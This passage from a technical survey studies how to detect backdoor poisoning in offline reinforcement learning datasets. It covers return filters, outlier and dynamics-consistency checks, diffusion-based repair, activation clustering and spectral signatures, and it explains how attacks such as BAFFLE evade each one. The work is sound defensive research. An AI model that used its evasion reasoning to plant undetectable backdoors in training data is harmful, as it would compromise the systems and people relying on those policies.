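Chen and colleagues' rule may also miss triggered falls, because it uses reward per step, which the Hopper figures above show a fall barely changes. An expert episode that a trigger ends at step 300 would still average about 3.6 per step and pass. The discounted version may be no better. As printed, its formula discounts from the start of the episode, and with γ = 0.99 it would score a 200-step run about three times as high as a 1,000-step run with the same reward at every step. Chen and colleagues may have intended to discount from each step onwards, which would penalize episodes that end early.

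### Poison with raised rewards

The poisoned episodes described so far record real failures. Attackers can also edit records after collection, which *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls transition-level poisoning. These edits don't have to produce low-return episodes.

Gong and colleagues set BAFFLE's reward no higher than the 75th percentile, partly because many very high rewards would look suspicious. A cap on rewards is therefore unlikely to catch the poison. Zhao also attaches high rewards to harmful actions.

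In Half-Cheetah's medium dataset, BAFFLE alters about 100 of the 1,000 steps in every episode, so each episode's new return is roughly 90% of the old one plus 100 times the attacker's reward. This shifts all the returns in the same way and hardly changes their order. About 10% of the transitions on either side of any return threshold are therefore poisoned, and filtering by return discards data without removing more poison than deleting episodes at random.

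Filtering out low-reward episodes can increase the share of poisoned data if the attacker concentrates the edits in a few episodes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 episodes of equal length, and the attacker rewrites every step of 100 of them to have the 75th-percentile reward. These episodes will probably outscore nearly all the clean ones, because a clean episode mixes high and low rewards. A filter that removes the worse half of the clean episodes and none of the poisoned ones raises the poisoned share from 10% to 18% of episodes. Keeping only the top 10% of episodes could leave almost only poisoned ones. Hong and colleagues' weighting has the same weakness, since it would sample the attacker's episodes most often.

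An attacker could also leave the rewards unchanged and get past a quality filter by editing only successful episodes, much as Dai and colleagues keep only the longer trajectories for their attack.

### Telling the two causes of failure apart

Three kinds of extra information could help, each against some attacks and not others.

A defender who has a trusted reward function can recompute the rewards and find any that an attacker raised, but this check does not catch real failures marked with a trigger.

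Knowing which policy recorded each episode would allow fairer comparisons. A fall after 200 steps is unremarkable in a medium-expert dataset, but if the user knew that the expert had recorded that episode, it would stand out as much as in an expert-only dataset. Users often can't separate mixed datasets by policy. The mixture also spreads out the activations of clean records, which makes poisoned records harder to detect with filters that use hidden layers.

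An episode may contain clues about which policy recorded it. In *Decision Transformer*, a model that could see the last 50 steps of Pong scored 106.1, while one that saw a single step scored 2.5. The paper suggests that this is possibly because the earlier steps reveal which policy was acting. If so, a user could look for episodes that begin skilfully and suddenly turn clumsy. Good policies sometimes fail too, so some of these episodes would be clean. The check is useless if the attacker adds the trigger to failed episodes that were already in the dataset, because a weak policy recorded those from start to finish.

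The third kind of information is repeated visits to similar states. If many episodes pass through nearly the same state and only those with a certain pattern in their observations go on to fail, the pattern is suspicious. Hong and colleagues make a very simple comparison of this type by subtracting the return expected at an episode's starting state from the episode's actual return. This made no visible difference on the D4RL robots, probably because every episode starts in almost the same position. Comparisons later in an episode would be more informative, but a state made of 17 continuous measurements almost never recurs exactly, so the user has to decide what counts as similar.

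Defenders also have to search for the trigger pattern, and a wide search turns up coincidences. If 40% of clean episodes fail, the chance that ten clean episodes sharing a given pattern all fail is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. But there are 680 ways to choose three of Walker2D's 17 readings, and dividing each reading into ten ranges gives 680,000 possible patterns. If each pattern appeared in ten independent clean episodes, about 70 patterns would precede failure every time by chance. With 20 episodes per pattern, the expected number drops below 0.01. These figures are rough because real patterns overlap, but they suggest that a few dozen failed episodes containing the trigger could be detectable in principle, provided that few clean episodes contain the same values.

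## Outlier tests on transitions and trajectories

An episode's return is a single number that does not show the individual readings, torques and rewards an attacker has to edit. Outlier tests examine those values directly and score each record by how far it departs from the rest of the dataset. Researchers have mostly tried these tests on data with random errors, so predictions about how they would perform against BAFFLE and similar backdoors are inferred from how each attack edits its records, except where an experiment is named.

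### Ranges and percentiles

The simplest test flags a record if any of its values falls outside set limits. Some limits come from the task, such as the maximum torque of 1 in Walker2D. Others come from the data, such as the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles of each column.

Range checks work well against crude corruption. The *ADG* paper (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for repairing damaged offline datasets, replaces some rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. If clean rewards span 10 units of that interval, five in six replacements will fall outside the clean range. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) flips the sign of every positive reward in the trajectories it corrupts. An expert Walker2D reward of 4.9 would become −4.9, which the robot could earn only by moving backwards at almost six metres per second.

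A backdoor doesn't need extreme values. BAFFLE sets three velocity readings to their medians and the reward to its 75th percentile. Zhao sets one reading to its 95th percentile. To catch that reading, a test would have to flag the top 5% of its column. Doing the same for all 17 Walker2D readings would flag about 58% of clean records if the columns were independent.

### Exact repeats

A second test on single values counts how often each number occurs in its column. Continuous measurements occasionally repeat because computers store them with limited precision. There are about 8.4 million 32-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2. If a million readings were drawn uniformly at random from that interval, about 53,000 values would occur twice, but only one or two would occur five times.

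With 10% of a million transitions poisoned, BAFFLE's three fixed velocities and its fixed reward would appear together in 100,000 rows. Flagging rows that share all four values should catch nearly all of this poison with almost no false alarms. Gong and colleagues did not try this, and the three detection methods they tested all use the trained policy rather than the raw values.

Some clean data also contain many repeated values. Torques are often exactly −1 or 1 when a policy applies maximum force, overexposed pixels all have the maximum value, and AntMaze rewards are all 0 or 1. Repeats are more suspicious when they occur in the same rows of several unrelated columns.

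Noise removes the exact repeats but may leave a visible spike. Suppose an attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 1% of each column's spread. If the three velocities are roughly normal and independent, only about four clean records in the million will have all three readings within 2% of a standard deviation of the median, compared with about 87,000 poisoned records. A user could search all 680 sets of three readings for such a spike. The attacker would need much more noise to hide it, which would make the trigger harder for a policy to recognise.

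### Unusual combinations of values

Values that are ordinary on their own may rarely occur together. The Mahalanobis distance measures this by comparing a record with the average, taking into account how the columns normally vary together:

*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here μ is the vector of column means and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose two readings have a correlation of 0.9. A record in which both are one standard deviation above average has a *d*² of about 1.05. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, *d*² is 20, although a range check would pass both readings. The distance might therefore detect a trigger like Zhao's, which breaks a correlation between readings while keeping each one within its normal range.

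Choosing a threshold is harder. If 17 readings followed a joint normal distribution, *d*² would average 17 and exceed 41 for about one record in a thousand. But a walking robot's readings follow a cycle, and a mixed-quality dataset contains the cycles of several policies along with their stumbles and falls. The readings in an unpoisoned fall may be further from the average than those in any trigger.

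Poisoned records also distort the estimate of normal data. If poisoning makes the two readings above unrelated in 10% of records, their estimated correlation drops from 0.9 to about 0.81, and the distance of the mismatched record falls from 20 to 10.5. Estimating the covariance from the most central records reduces this effect, but may also exclude a minority of clean behaviour.

BAFFLE's trigger could make a record look more normal, since moving three uncorrelated readings to their medians lowers the expected *d*² from 17 to 14. But if two readings have a correlation of 0.9, fixing one of them at its median raises the pair's expected contribution from 2 to about 5.3. Whether the distance exposes BAFFLE therefore depends on which readings the attacker chose.

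*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) tests a defence by Bharti and colleagues that uses the covariance of clean states to find the main directions in which they vary, and removes everything else from new observations. In the Atari game Breakout, this removed a 3 × 3 white square from the corner of the screen but left in place a trigger based on the game's own tiles. The defence cleans the inputs of a finished policy and needs clean samples, so the result is only indirect evidence about filtering a dataset and doesn't give a precision or recall for it.

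### Neighbours and random cuts

Other density tests don't assume that the data have a single centre. A nearest-neighbour test puts the columns on a common scale, then scores each record by its distance to, say, the tenth-closest record. This suits mixed data better, since a clean record from a weak policy can have close neighbours from the same policy.

Poisoned records can also be each other's neighbours. If the 17 readings are independent and scaled to have a variance of 1, the average squared distance between two clean states is 34. Between two BAFFLE states, which share three readings, it is 28. The 100,000 BAFFLE states in the dataset form a dense group, so a test for isolated records may pass them all. Nearest-neighbour tests are better suited to small amounts of poison or to corruption that differs from record to record.

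The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it to select clean samples from noisy robot demonstrations. The method ranks samples by LOF, treats the half with the lowest scores as clean and trains a repair model on them. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object, the final policy succeeded 53.8% of the time when the repair model was trained on 90% of the samples, and 87.8% when it was trained on 60%. Training it on less than half hurt performance. These results concern noisy demonstrations rather than a backdoor, and the method assumes that at least half the data is clean.

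An isolation forest cuts the data at random values of randomly chosen columns until each record is alone. Outliers tend to need fewer cuts. The usual score is

score(*x*) = 2^(−*h*(*x*)/*c*(*n*))

where *h*(*x*) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the record and *c*(*n*) is the average for a sample of *n* records. Scores near 1 indicate outliers. The method is fast on large datasets, but each cut uses one column, so it is not very sensitive to a broken correlation. BAFFLE's repeated values may even lower the score, because no cut in a velocity column can separate two records with the same reading.

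### When the next state contradicts the action

All the tests described so far can mistake clean failures for poison, because failures are unusual. A consistency check avoids much of this problem. A falling robot obeys the same physics as a walking one, so each recorded step should still follow from the one before.

In BAFFLE's poisoned records, the next state often contradicts the action. Suppose a torque of 0.8 speeds up a knee joint, and the next state contains the higher speed. The attacker replaces the torque with −0.8 but keeps the next state, so the record pairs a push in one direction with an acceleration in the other. Zhao's attack leaves the same contradiction, since it changes the state, action and reward but keeps the original next state.

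To find such contradictions, a user can train a dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which several models each predict a normal distribution over next states. A filter could use the scaled error

error(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = Σ_*j* [(*s′*_*j* − μ_*j*(*s*, *a*)) / σ_*j*(*s*, *a*)]²

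where μ_*j* and σ_*j* are the predicted mean and standard deviation of reading *j*. Dividing by σ_*j* allows for steps that are hard to predict, such as those when a foot hits the ground.

Disagreement among the models measures their uncertainty about a state-action pair. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL treats a pair as unknown when the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the spread of predictions to measure uncertainty. Both use it to keep policies away from poorly covered actions, not to find poison. Disagreement is computed without the stored next state, so it can't show whether that state contradicts the predictions. It would also be low for a backdoor with 100,000 examples, because the models have plenty of data there.

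Prediction error has a related weakness, because the model learns from the poisoned dataset. A competent policy usually takes similar actions in similar states, so a flexible model could learn to ignore the recorded action whenever the trigger is present and predict the next state from the current state alone. The poisoned records would then have small errors. Users can try removing the records with the largest errors and training again. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) mentions an existing defence, TRIM, that removes a fraction of suspicious points based on how far they deviate. But if the first model already fits the poisoned records, the largest errors may be on clean records of falls.

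A user who has the simulator can test transitions without a learned model. They put the robot in the stored state, apply the stored action and compare the result with the stored next state. The simulator has to be the same version that produced the data, and this test is impossible for recordings of real machines or patients.

A filter could also predict the action from a state and the next state, then flag records whose stored action differs greatly from the prediction. *BiTrajDiff* (Qing, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating extra training data, trains one network to make this prediction and another to predict the reward. The filter would check the field that attackers most need to change, but a network trained on poisoned data could again learn the link between the trigger and the bad action.

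BAFFLE's trigger makes recorded joint speeds inconsistent with the recorded changes in joint angle. A Walker2D step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a joint turning at 3 radians per second moves about 0.024 radians. If the attacker overwrites that speed with a median of 0.2, the expected movement falls to 0.0016 radians, but the stored angles still show the larger change. Comparing speeds with changes in angle needs no trained model, so poisoned data can't corrupt the check. The check needs some tolerance because joint speeds change during a step, and it won't work for readings that have no matching position in the data.

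### Recomputing the reward

A user who knows the reward function can also check the stored rewards against it. Walker2D's observation leaves out the robot's horizontal position, so the user has to estimate the robot's speed during a step from its forward velocities before and after the step.

This check should catch most of the rewards BAFFLE changes, but not those whose new value is close to the original. If clean rewards follow a normal distribution and the estimate is accurate to within a tenth of a standard deviation, recall would be about 94%. The other 6% or so of poisoned records would pass because their original reward was already near the 75th percentile.

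Recomputing the reward is much less useful for finding a changed action. The six Walker2D torques together can alter the reward by at most 0.006. If an attacker replaces only actions, as Liu and colleagues do in one test by setting 30% of actions to zero, the reward stays almost exactly right and only the next state gives good evidence of the change.

### Matching each next state with the following row

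Some files store each transition in full, with its own copy of the next state. In a clean file, that copy is identical to the state in the following transition of the same episode. If an attacker adds a trigger to a state but not to the copy in the previous transition, the two no longer match. Comparing them requires no model or threshold, and would catch every state poisoned this way except those at the start of an episode. It would also catch changes to the next state alone, one of the four types of corruption tested in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024).

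Files with one row per step, such as TensorFlow's copies of the D4RL data, have no second copy of each state to compare. Liu and colleagues point out that an edited state in such files belongs to two transitions, as the end of one and the start of the next. If an attacker adds the trigger to a random 10% of states, about 19% of transitions will contain it.

| Storage format | Transitions affected by editing one state | Suitable check |
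|---|---|---|
| Full transitions in order | One | Compare each next state with the following state |
| One row per step | Two | Measure the dynamics error of both transitions |
| Full transitions, shuffled | One | Look for states that match no stored next state |

The test in the last row works because continuous readings almost never match exactly by chance. In a complete file, every state except the first of an episode should also appear as the next state of another record. A poisoned state would have no such match. If the user has only a sample of the records, many clean states won't have a match either.

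Gong and colleagues describe their data as triples of state, action and reward, with no separate next state, so this check might have nothing to compare in their files. Zhao's records include the old next state. Converting full transitions to rows discards the second copy of each state, so a user should run the check before converting.

An attacker can defeat the check by putting the trigger in both copies of the state. The previous transition then ends in a state that its action would not have produced, so a dynamics model may still detect the poison. Correcting the poisoned transition's own next state is harder, because the attacker needs a simulator or a good model to predict where the harmful action would lead, and the new next state will no longer match the rest of the episode.

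None of these checks work if the poisoned events really happened. This can occur when an attacker interferes with data collection, which *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls trajectory-level poisoning. For example, if an attacker makes a simulated robot fail whenever a real feature of the environment appears, the recorded actions, rewards and next states will all be consistent with one another.

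Edited episodes can still be physically consistent. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) studies how to remove the influence of bad demonstrations from a trained policy. For one test, it mirrors 80 of 286 episodes in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, so that the block moves towards the wrong goal. The mirrored positions still fit the motion of a rigid block exactly, so a check on the block's motion would pass all 80 episodes.

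### Scoring a whole trajectory

To delete whole trajectories, a filter has to combine the scores of each trajectory's steps. A short trigger barely changes the average score, which is the obvious one to use.

Suppose clean steps have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one trajectory of 1,000 steps, an attacker shows the trigger for 20 steps, and the scores of those 20 steps average 4. The table compares this trajectory with a clean one. The last two columns give the difference between the two trajectories, measured in standard deviations. The first of these columns is for the case where all clean trajectories have the same underlying average, and the second is for the case where those averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, as they might in a mixed-quality dataset. The calculation treats steps as independent.

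| Trajectory score | Clean | With trigger | Difference, same average | Difference, varying average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all steps | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Highest step | 3.2 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Mean of top 2% of steps | 2.4 | 4.1 | 15 | 7 |

In the mixed dataset, a trajectory's average step score is useless. Its highest step score works well here, but real scores often include a few extreme values, and a single bad sensor reading could make a clean trajectory look poisoned. Averaging the top 2% of step scores is less sensitive to such values. This works best when the chosen percentage is close to the share of steps that contain the trigger, which the user doesn't know.

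If the abnormal steps are consecutive, the user can also take the highest average score over any 20-step window. In this example, that would be about 0.7 for a clean trajectory and 4 for the poisoned one. Neighbouring steps in real data have similar scores, so a stumble in a clean trajectory could also produce a high average.

None of these summaries suit BAFFLE's scattered poison, so there the filter has to use the step scores to delete individual transitions.

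Sequence models offer another way to score steps, since they can take earlier ones into account. A model trained to predict each step *x*_*t* from those before it gives a trajectory the log-likelihood

log *p*(τ) = Σ_*t* log *p*(*x*_*t* | *x*_1, …, *x*_*t*−1)

Low values indicate unusual trajectories. The total depends on the trajectory's length, and dividing by the length gives an average, which has the same problem as before. Looking at the least likely steps or windows would work better.

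Constant triggers can also make poisoned states appear more likely than clean ones. For continuous data, *p* is a density and can be very large when a model predicts a value precisely. Suppose a model learns that three readings nearly always take the same values when the trigger appears, and predicts them with a hundredth of their usual standard deviation. This multiplies the density by about a million. Even if the model assigns the trigger a probability of only 10% at each step, poisoned states could have about 100,000 times the density of clean ones. A filter that flags only low likelihoods would keep them, so users should inspect unusually high values too.

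To compute reconstruction error, a network compresses a record or window into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. The score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Random noise is hard to rebuild because it has no pattern, but the network may learn to rebuild a trigger that appears thousands of times in the training data.

### Detecting and repairing corruption with a diffusion model

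Liu and colleagues combine several of these ideas in Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery (ADG). A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to the data during training. If it has learned what clean trajectories look like, it should also detect noise that was already in the dataset.

An ordinary diffusion model trained on corrupted records learns to reproduce the corruption. Liu and colleagues therefore add enough noise to every record to make clean and corrupted ones look much alike. They train the detector only at noise levels 30 to 100 on a scale of 100. In their tests, starting at level 30 missed fewer corrupted records than starting at 15 or 50.

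The detector reads a window of 11 steps and scores only the middle one:

*e*(*z*_*t*) = ‖ε_θ(τ_*t*, *k*_a)_middle‖²

Here *z*_*t* is either the state or the state, action and reward together, τ_*t* is the window around it, *k*_a is noise level 30, and ε_θ is the model's noise estimate. ADG rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treats records above 0.20 as corrupted. It then trains a second diffusion model on the remaining records and uses that model to repair the flagged ones. The surrounding steps clearly help detection, which improved considerably as the window grew from one step to seven and little after that.

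In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues corrupted either 30% of the states or 30% of the state-action-reward triples. Random corruption added noise of up to one standard deviation to every reading. Adversarial corruption stayed within the same limits but used the changes that most reduced a trained model's Q-values. The table gives average normalised scores before and after repair over 12 datasets from robot walking, kitchen and hand-control tasks.

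| Corruption | CQL | IQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 10.6 → 15.4 | 24.9 → 37.4 | 45.0 → 58.3 |
| Random, all three fields | 0.9 → 10.2 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.7 → 41.0 |
| Adversarial, states | 12.2 → 14.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 46.2 → 60.4 |
| Adversarial, all three fields | 0.8 → 9.5 | 33.6 → 42.0 | 47.8 → 54.1 |

Every average improved, though some of the paper's percentages make the gains look larger than they are. CQL's 1,033% improvement, for example, is a rise from 0.9 to 10.2. A few individual results got worse. IQL's score fell from 15.3 to 6.7 with Gaussian noise and a tenth of the Walker2D medium-replay data. The method adds fairly little computing time. Detection, repair and the training of both models took 0.78 hours on the full Walker2D medium-replay dataset, compared with 3.90 hours to train IQL.

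Liu and colleagues also tested deleting the flagged records instead of repairing them. This did not consistently help IQL or a more robust version of it, and a stricter threshold of 0.10 did no better. The repaired dataset gave better results even when they used the true labels to delete the corrupted records that the detector had missed. They attribute the weaker results of deletion to the loss of data. For ordinary corruption, repair seems preferable to deletion.

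None of these tests included a trigger. The adversarial corruption lowers a policy's overall performance, and so does the random noise that *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) adds to 30% of its offline data.

A backdoor would probably be harder for ADG to detect than random noise. Unlike the noise, BAFFLE's trigger is the same each time, so the detector could learn it as a normal feature of the data. The trigger also changes the state less: with readings scaled to have a variance of 1, Liu and colleagues' noise moves a 17-reading state by an average squared distance of about 5.7, compared with about 3 for setting three readings to their medians. In their analysis of Gaussian noise, the strength of the detector's signal grows with the square of the noise level. However, BAFFLE's poisoned steps are scattered, and a window of 11 steps would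 usually include several clean ones whose velocities are inconsistent with the trigger, which could make it easier to detect.

If ADG checks only the states, its repair might remove a backdoor's trigger but leave the harmful action and its raised reward. This would weaken the backdoor, but it would also teach the policy to take harmful actions in ordinary states. A user worried about backdoors could avoid this by having ADG check the state, action and reward together, or by deleting flagged records instead of repairing them.

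## Activation clustering and spectral signatures on policy networks

The checks described so far score the recorded numbers directly. Activation clustering and spectral signatures instead require the user to train a network on the suspect data and look for poison in its activations. Researchers designed both methods for image classifiers, where they often find nearly all the poison. On policies trained with BAFFLE's data, the results range from perfect to worse than flagging at random.

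### Activation clustering

A backdoored classifier may give the same label to a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticky note, but it relies on different features in each image. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the network's activations in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). (They are not the Chen and colleagues who filtered episodes by average reward.) Their method has five steps.

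1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and keep the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the activations by class.
4. Reduce each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.

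K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also points out. The user still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to tell.

- **Relative size.** A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, while a class with 10% poison splits about 90–10. A user who can assume a maximum poisoning rate flags any cluster smaller than that.
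- **Silhouette score.** This compares each example's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one. A score near 1 means two well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
- **Reclassification.** The user trains a new classifier without the suspicious cluster and runs the removed examples through it. If more of them receive some other label than their recorded one, the cluster is probably poisoned.

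On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clustering the activations gave an average F1 score of 0.9996 with 10% poison, while clustering the raw pixels gave 0.16. The method also found all the poison, with no false alarms, in traffic signs and in film reviews where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text.

Deciding which clusters to delete was harder. Reclassification distinguished poisoned clusters from clean ones most clearly. Its score is the number of removed examples that received their recorded label, divided by the number that received the most common other label. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. Size was less reliable, since two of the ten clean classes split 70–30. The silhouette score failed on warning signs, the most varied traffic-sign class, where it was 0.09 both with and without poison, even though the two clusters separated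 the poison perfectly. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports heavy overlap between the silhouette scores of image sets with and without triggers.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two clusters. If the poisoned examples in a class form a group some distance from the clean ones, they stretch the activations along the line between the groups. The method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

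score(*x*_*i*) = ((*R*(*x*_*i*) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

Here *R*(*x*_*i*) is the activation vector for example *i*, *R̄* is the average for its class, and *v* is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred activations *R*(*x*_*i*) − *R̄*. The user supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, deletes 1.5 times that many from the top of each class's ranking, and retrains from scratch. The scores take little computation. For a hidden layer with 256 units, *v* comes from a 256 × 256 covariance matrix, even if the dataset has millions of records.

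Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if they are far enough apart. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, with ε below one half, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the group means μ_D (clean) and μ_W (poisoned) satisfy

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

then there is a threshold that more than 1 − ε of the poisoned examples exceed and fewer than ε of the clean ones do. At 10% poison, the means have to be about 7.7σ apart. At 1%, they have to be about 24σ apart.

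The guarantee allows many false alarms. If 10% of a class is poisoned, the threshold catches at least 90% of the poisoned examples, or 9% of the class, but almost as many clean examples may also exceed it. Precision could then be only slightly above 50%. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary, so real data may separate well at shorter distances.

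Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, and added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger. One round of deletion removed all the poison in nine of the 16 runs in the main results. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained. In two examples with a single-pixel trigger, the poison raised the largest singular value by 35% and 85%. However, the 2021 overview describes the poisoned and clean representations as poorly separated for single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, so the method's success may depend on the details of the attack and the network.

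The method can also fail completely on images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests it on poisoned images whose activations barely differ from those of clean ones. The defender knew which class was poisoned. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender flagged 135. Flagging 135 at random would catch about 17 poisoned images, but the method caught none in most of the tests.

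Neither method worked well on raw images. Tran and colleagues explain that training amplifies the trigger because it strongly predicts the label. Robot recordings may not need this amplification. BAFFLE's three repeated velocities are easy to find in the raw columns, and activations can obscure them by mixing them with everything else the policy uses.

### What changes when the network is a policy

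Walker2D's actions are six continuous torques, so there are no classes. A user can pool all the records, but then the activations vary with the action as well as with the poison. Many policies compute the action from the last hidden layer's activations *h* as

*a* = tanh(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* and *b* are learned weights. A trigger that changes the action must therefore change *h*, which seems promising for detection. But a walking robot's torques swing back and forth during every stride, so clean activations may move just as far. BAFFLE's harmful action also depends on the state, which means that the poisoned activations may be spread out too.

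The policy's input is the state alone. The recorded action and reward affect its activations only through training, which has two consequences:

- If an attacker replaces actions but leaves states unchanged, as He and colleagues do, a poisoned record has exactly the same activations as a clean record with the same state. The filter cannot tell them apart.
- The filter can find a backdoor only if the defender's own training run learned it. A value-based method might ignore real failures marked with a trigger, so its activations might show nothing unusual. Someone who later used the "cleaned" data for behavioural cloning could still end up with the backdoor.

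Mixed skill levels in a dataset are another problem, although experiments on mixed image classes seem to suggest that the poison might still be detectable. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and still removed every poisoned image from it. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and got F1 scores above 0.99.

Chen and colleagues' result may not carry over to mixed-quality datasets, judging by their explanation for it. A classifier that gives 7, 8 and 9 the same label never has to learn the differences between them, so their activations stay fairly close together. The poisoned images come from another class, which the network does have to distinguish. In a mixed-quality dataset, however, a weak policy and an expert often take different actions, so a network that imitates both has to infer from the robot's posture and speed which one to copy.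 Training therefore amplifies the difference in skill as well as the trigger.

### An illustration of skill hiding poison

The numbers below are an illustration, not measurements from a trained policy. Suppose a dataset contains equal amounts of data from two policies, and the average activations of the two groups are a distance *D* apart. This adds *D*²/4 to the variance along the line between them. An attacker poisons a share *e* of the transitions, chosen equally from both groups, and the trigger shifts their activations by a distance *d* at right angles to that line. This adds *e*(1 − *e*)*d*² to the variance in the direction of the shift. If the activations otherwise vary equally in both directions, the poison determines the top singular vector only if

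*d* > *D* / (2√(*e*(1 − *e*)))

The table shows the shift this requires. The last column gives the larger shift needed to meet Tran and colleagues' condition, in which σ² is at least *D*²/4 because it includes the gap between the skill groups.

| Poisoned share of transitions | Shift needed to dominate | Shift needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7*D* | 3.9*D* |
| 5% | 2.3*D* | 5.5*D* |
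| 1% | 5.0*D* | 12*D* |

If the shift is too small to dominate, the spectral scores measure skill. Poisoned and clean records then score similarly, and the method is about as precise as random flagging.

K-means has the same difficulty. It looks for the split that removes the most variance. Splitting by skill removes *D*²/4 and splitting by poison removes *e*(1 − *e*)*d*², so k-means splits by skill over the same range of shifts. The result could be worse than random if the skill groups are unequal. With 80% medium data and 20% expert data, a rule that deletes small clusters might delete all the expert data and keep most of the poison.

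Gait can have the same effect as skill, even when all the data comes from a single policy. If the activations trace a circle of radius *r* once per stride, this adds *r*²/2 to the variance in each of two directions. Poisoned data making up 10% of the dataset then has to shift the activations by about 2.4*r* to add more variance in one direction than the gait does. At 1%, the shift has to be about 7.1*r*.

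A user could also score records along the second, third and later singular vectors, one of which may separate poisoned records from clean ones, but it is hard to tell which. Some of the others will reflect turns, stumbles or falls, so deleting the extreme records in every direction would remove a lot of clean data.

An attack can become harder to detect without becoming weaker. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that, in models trained on program code, every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. In the illustration above, 1% is the poisoning rate at which the poison needs the largest shift to stand out.

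### Critics, sequence models and action bins

Most of the value-based algorithms also train a critic network, which estimates Q-values. Its input includes the recorded action, so a filter that uses the critic's activations for each recorded state-action pair could at least respond to records in which only the action was changed.

It is less clear whether the critic's activations separate BAFFLE's poisoned records from clean ones. BAFFLE gives harmful actions good rewards and leaves the next state unchanged, so the target values for those actions look ordinary. The last hidden layer only has to produce one number, so it could represent poisoned and clean records with the same value similarly. CQL's critic might separate them better, because CQL pushes down the values of actions the dataset doesn't support, and the critic has to detect the trigger to give the harmful actions high values. In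 any critic, much of the variation in activations will probably reflect how well the robot is doing, so mixed skill in the dataset is a problem here too.

A Decision Transformer's activations can depend on even more of the record, since its input includes earlier actions and the return-to-go. The user has to choose which position in the sequence to examine. At the position where the model predicts an action, it has not yet received that action as input. One step later it has received the action, but the new state and return-to-go will also have changed the activations.

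Another option is to create artificial classes by dividing the actions into bins. Splitting each of Walker2D's six torques at zero gives 64 bins, averaging about 15,600 records each in a dataset of a million. Records in the same bin have similar actions, so the user is again looking for different causes of the same output. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) explains that activation clustering should work because the model relies on different features to reach the same prediction for a clean and a poisoned example.

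Binning can also make the size rule delete clean records instead of poisoned ones. A harmful action may be rare in clean data, so poisoned records could make up most of its bin. Suppose 100,000 of a million records are poisoned, and one bin contains 20,000 of these but only 9,000 clean records. Even if k-means separates them perfectly, the rule deletes the clean records because they form the smaller cluster, with 31% of the bin. Tran and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to this bin either, because it assumes that less than half the data is poisoned.

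### An early test on traffic control

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, tried both methods, using a very simple form of action bins, on a policy that controls one automated car on a circular track and learns to prevent traffic jams. The trigger is a combination of plausible speeds and distances. In one attack, the car is travelling at about 4.0 metres per second, 2.4 metres behind a car moving at 2.0 metres per second. The backdoored policy then accelerates into the car in front instead of braking.

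Wang and colleagues examined 80,000 genuine samples and 800 trigger samples, so about 1% were poisoned. For the spectral method, they analysed acceleration and deceleration separately. In every case they plotted, the trigger samples' scores fell within the range of the genuine samples' scores. Activation clustering with ICA and two clusters did not separate the samples either.

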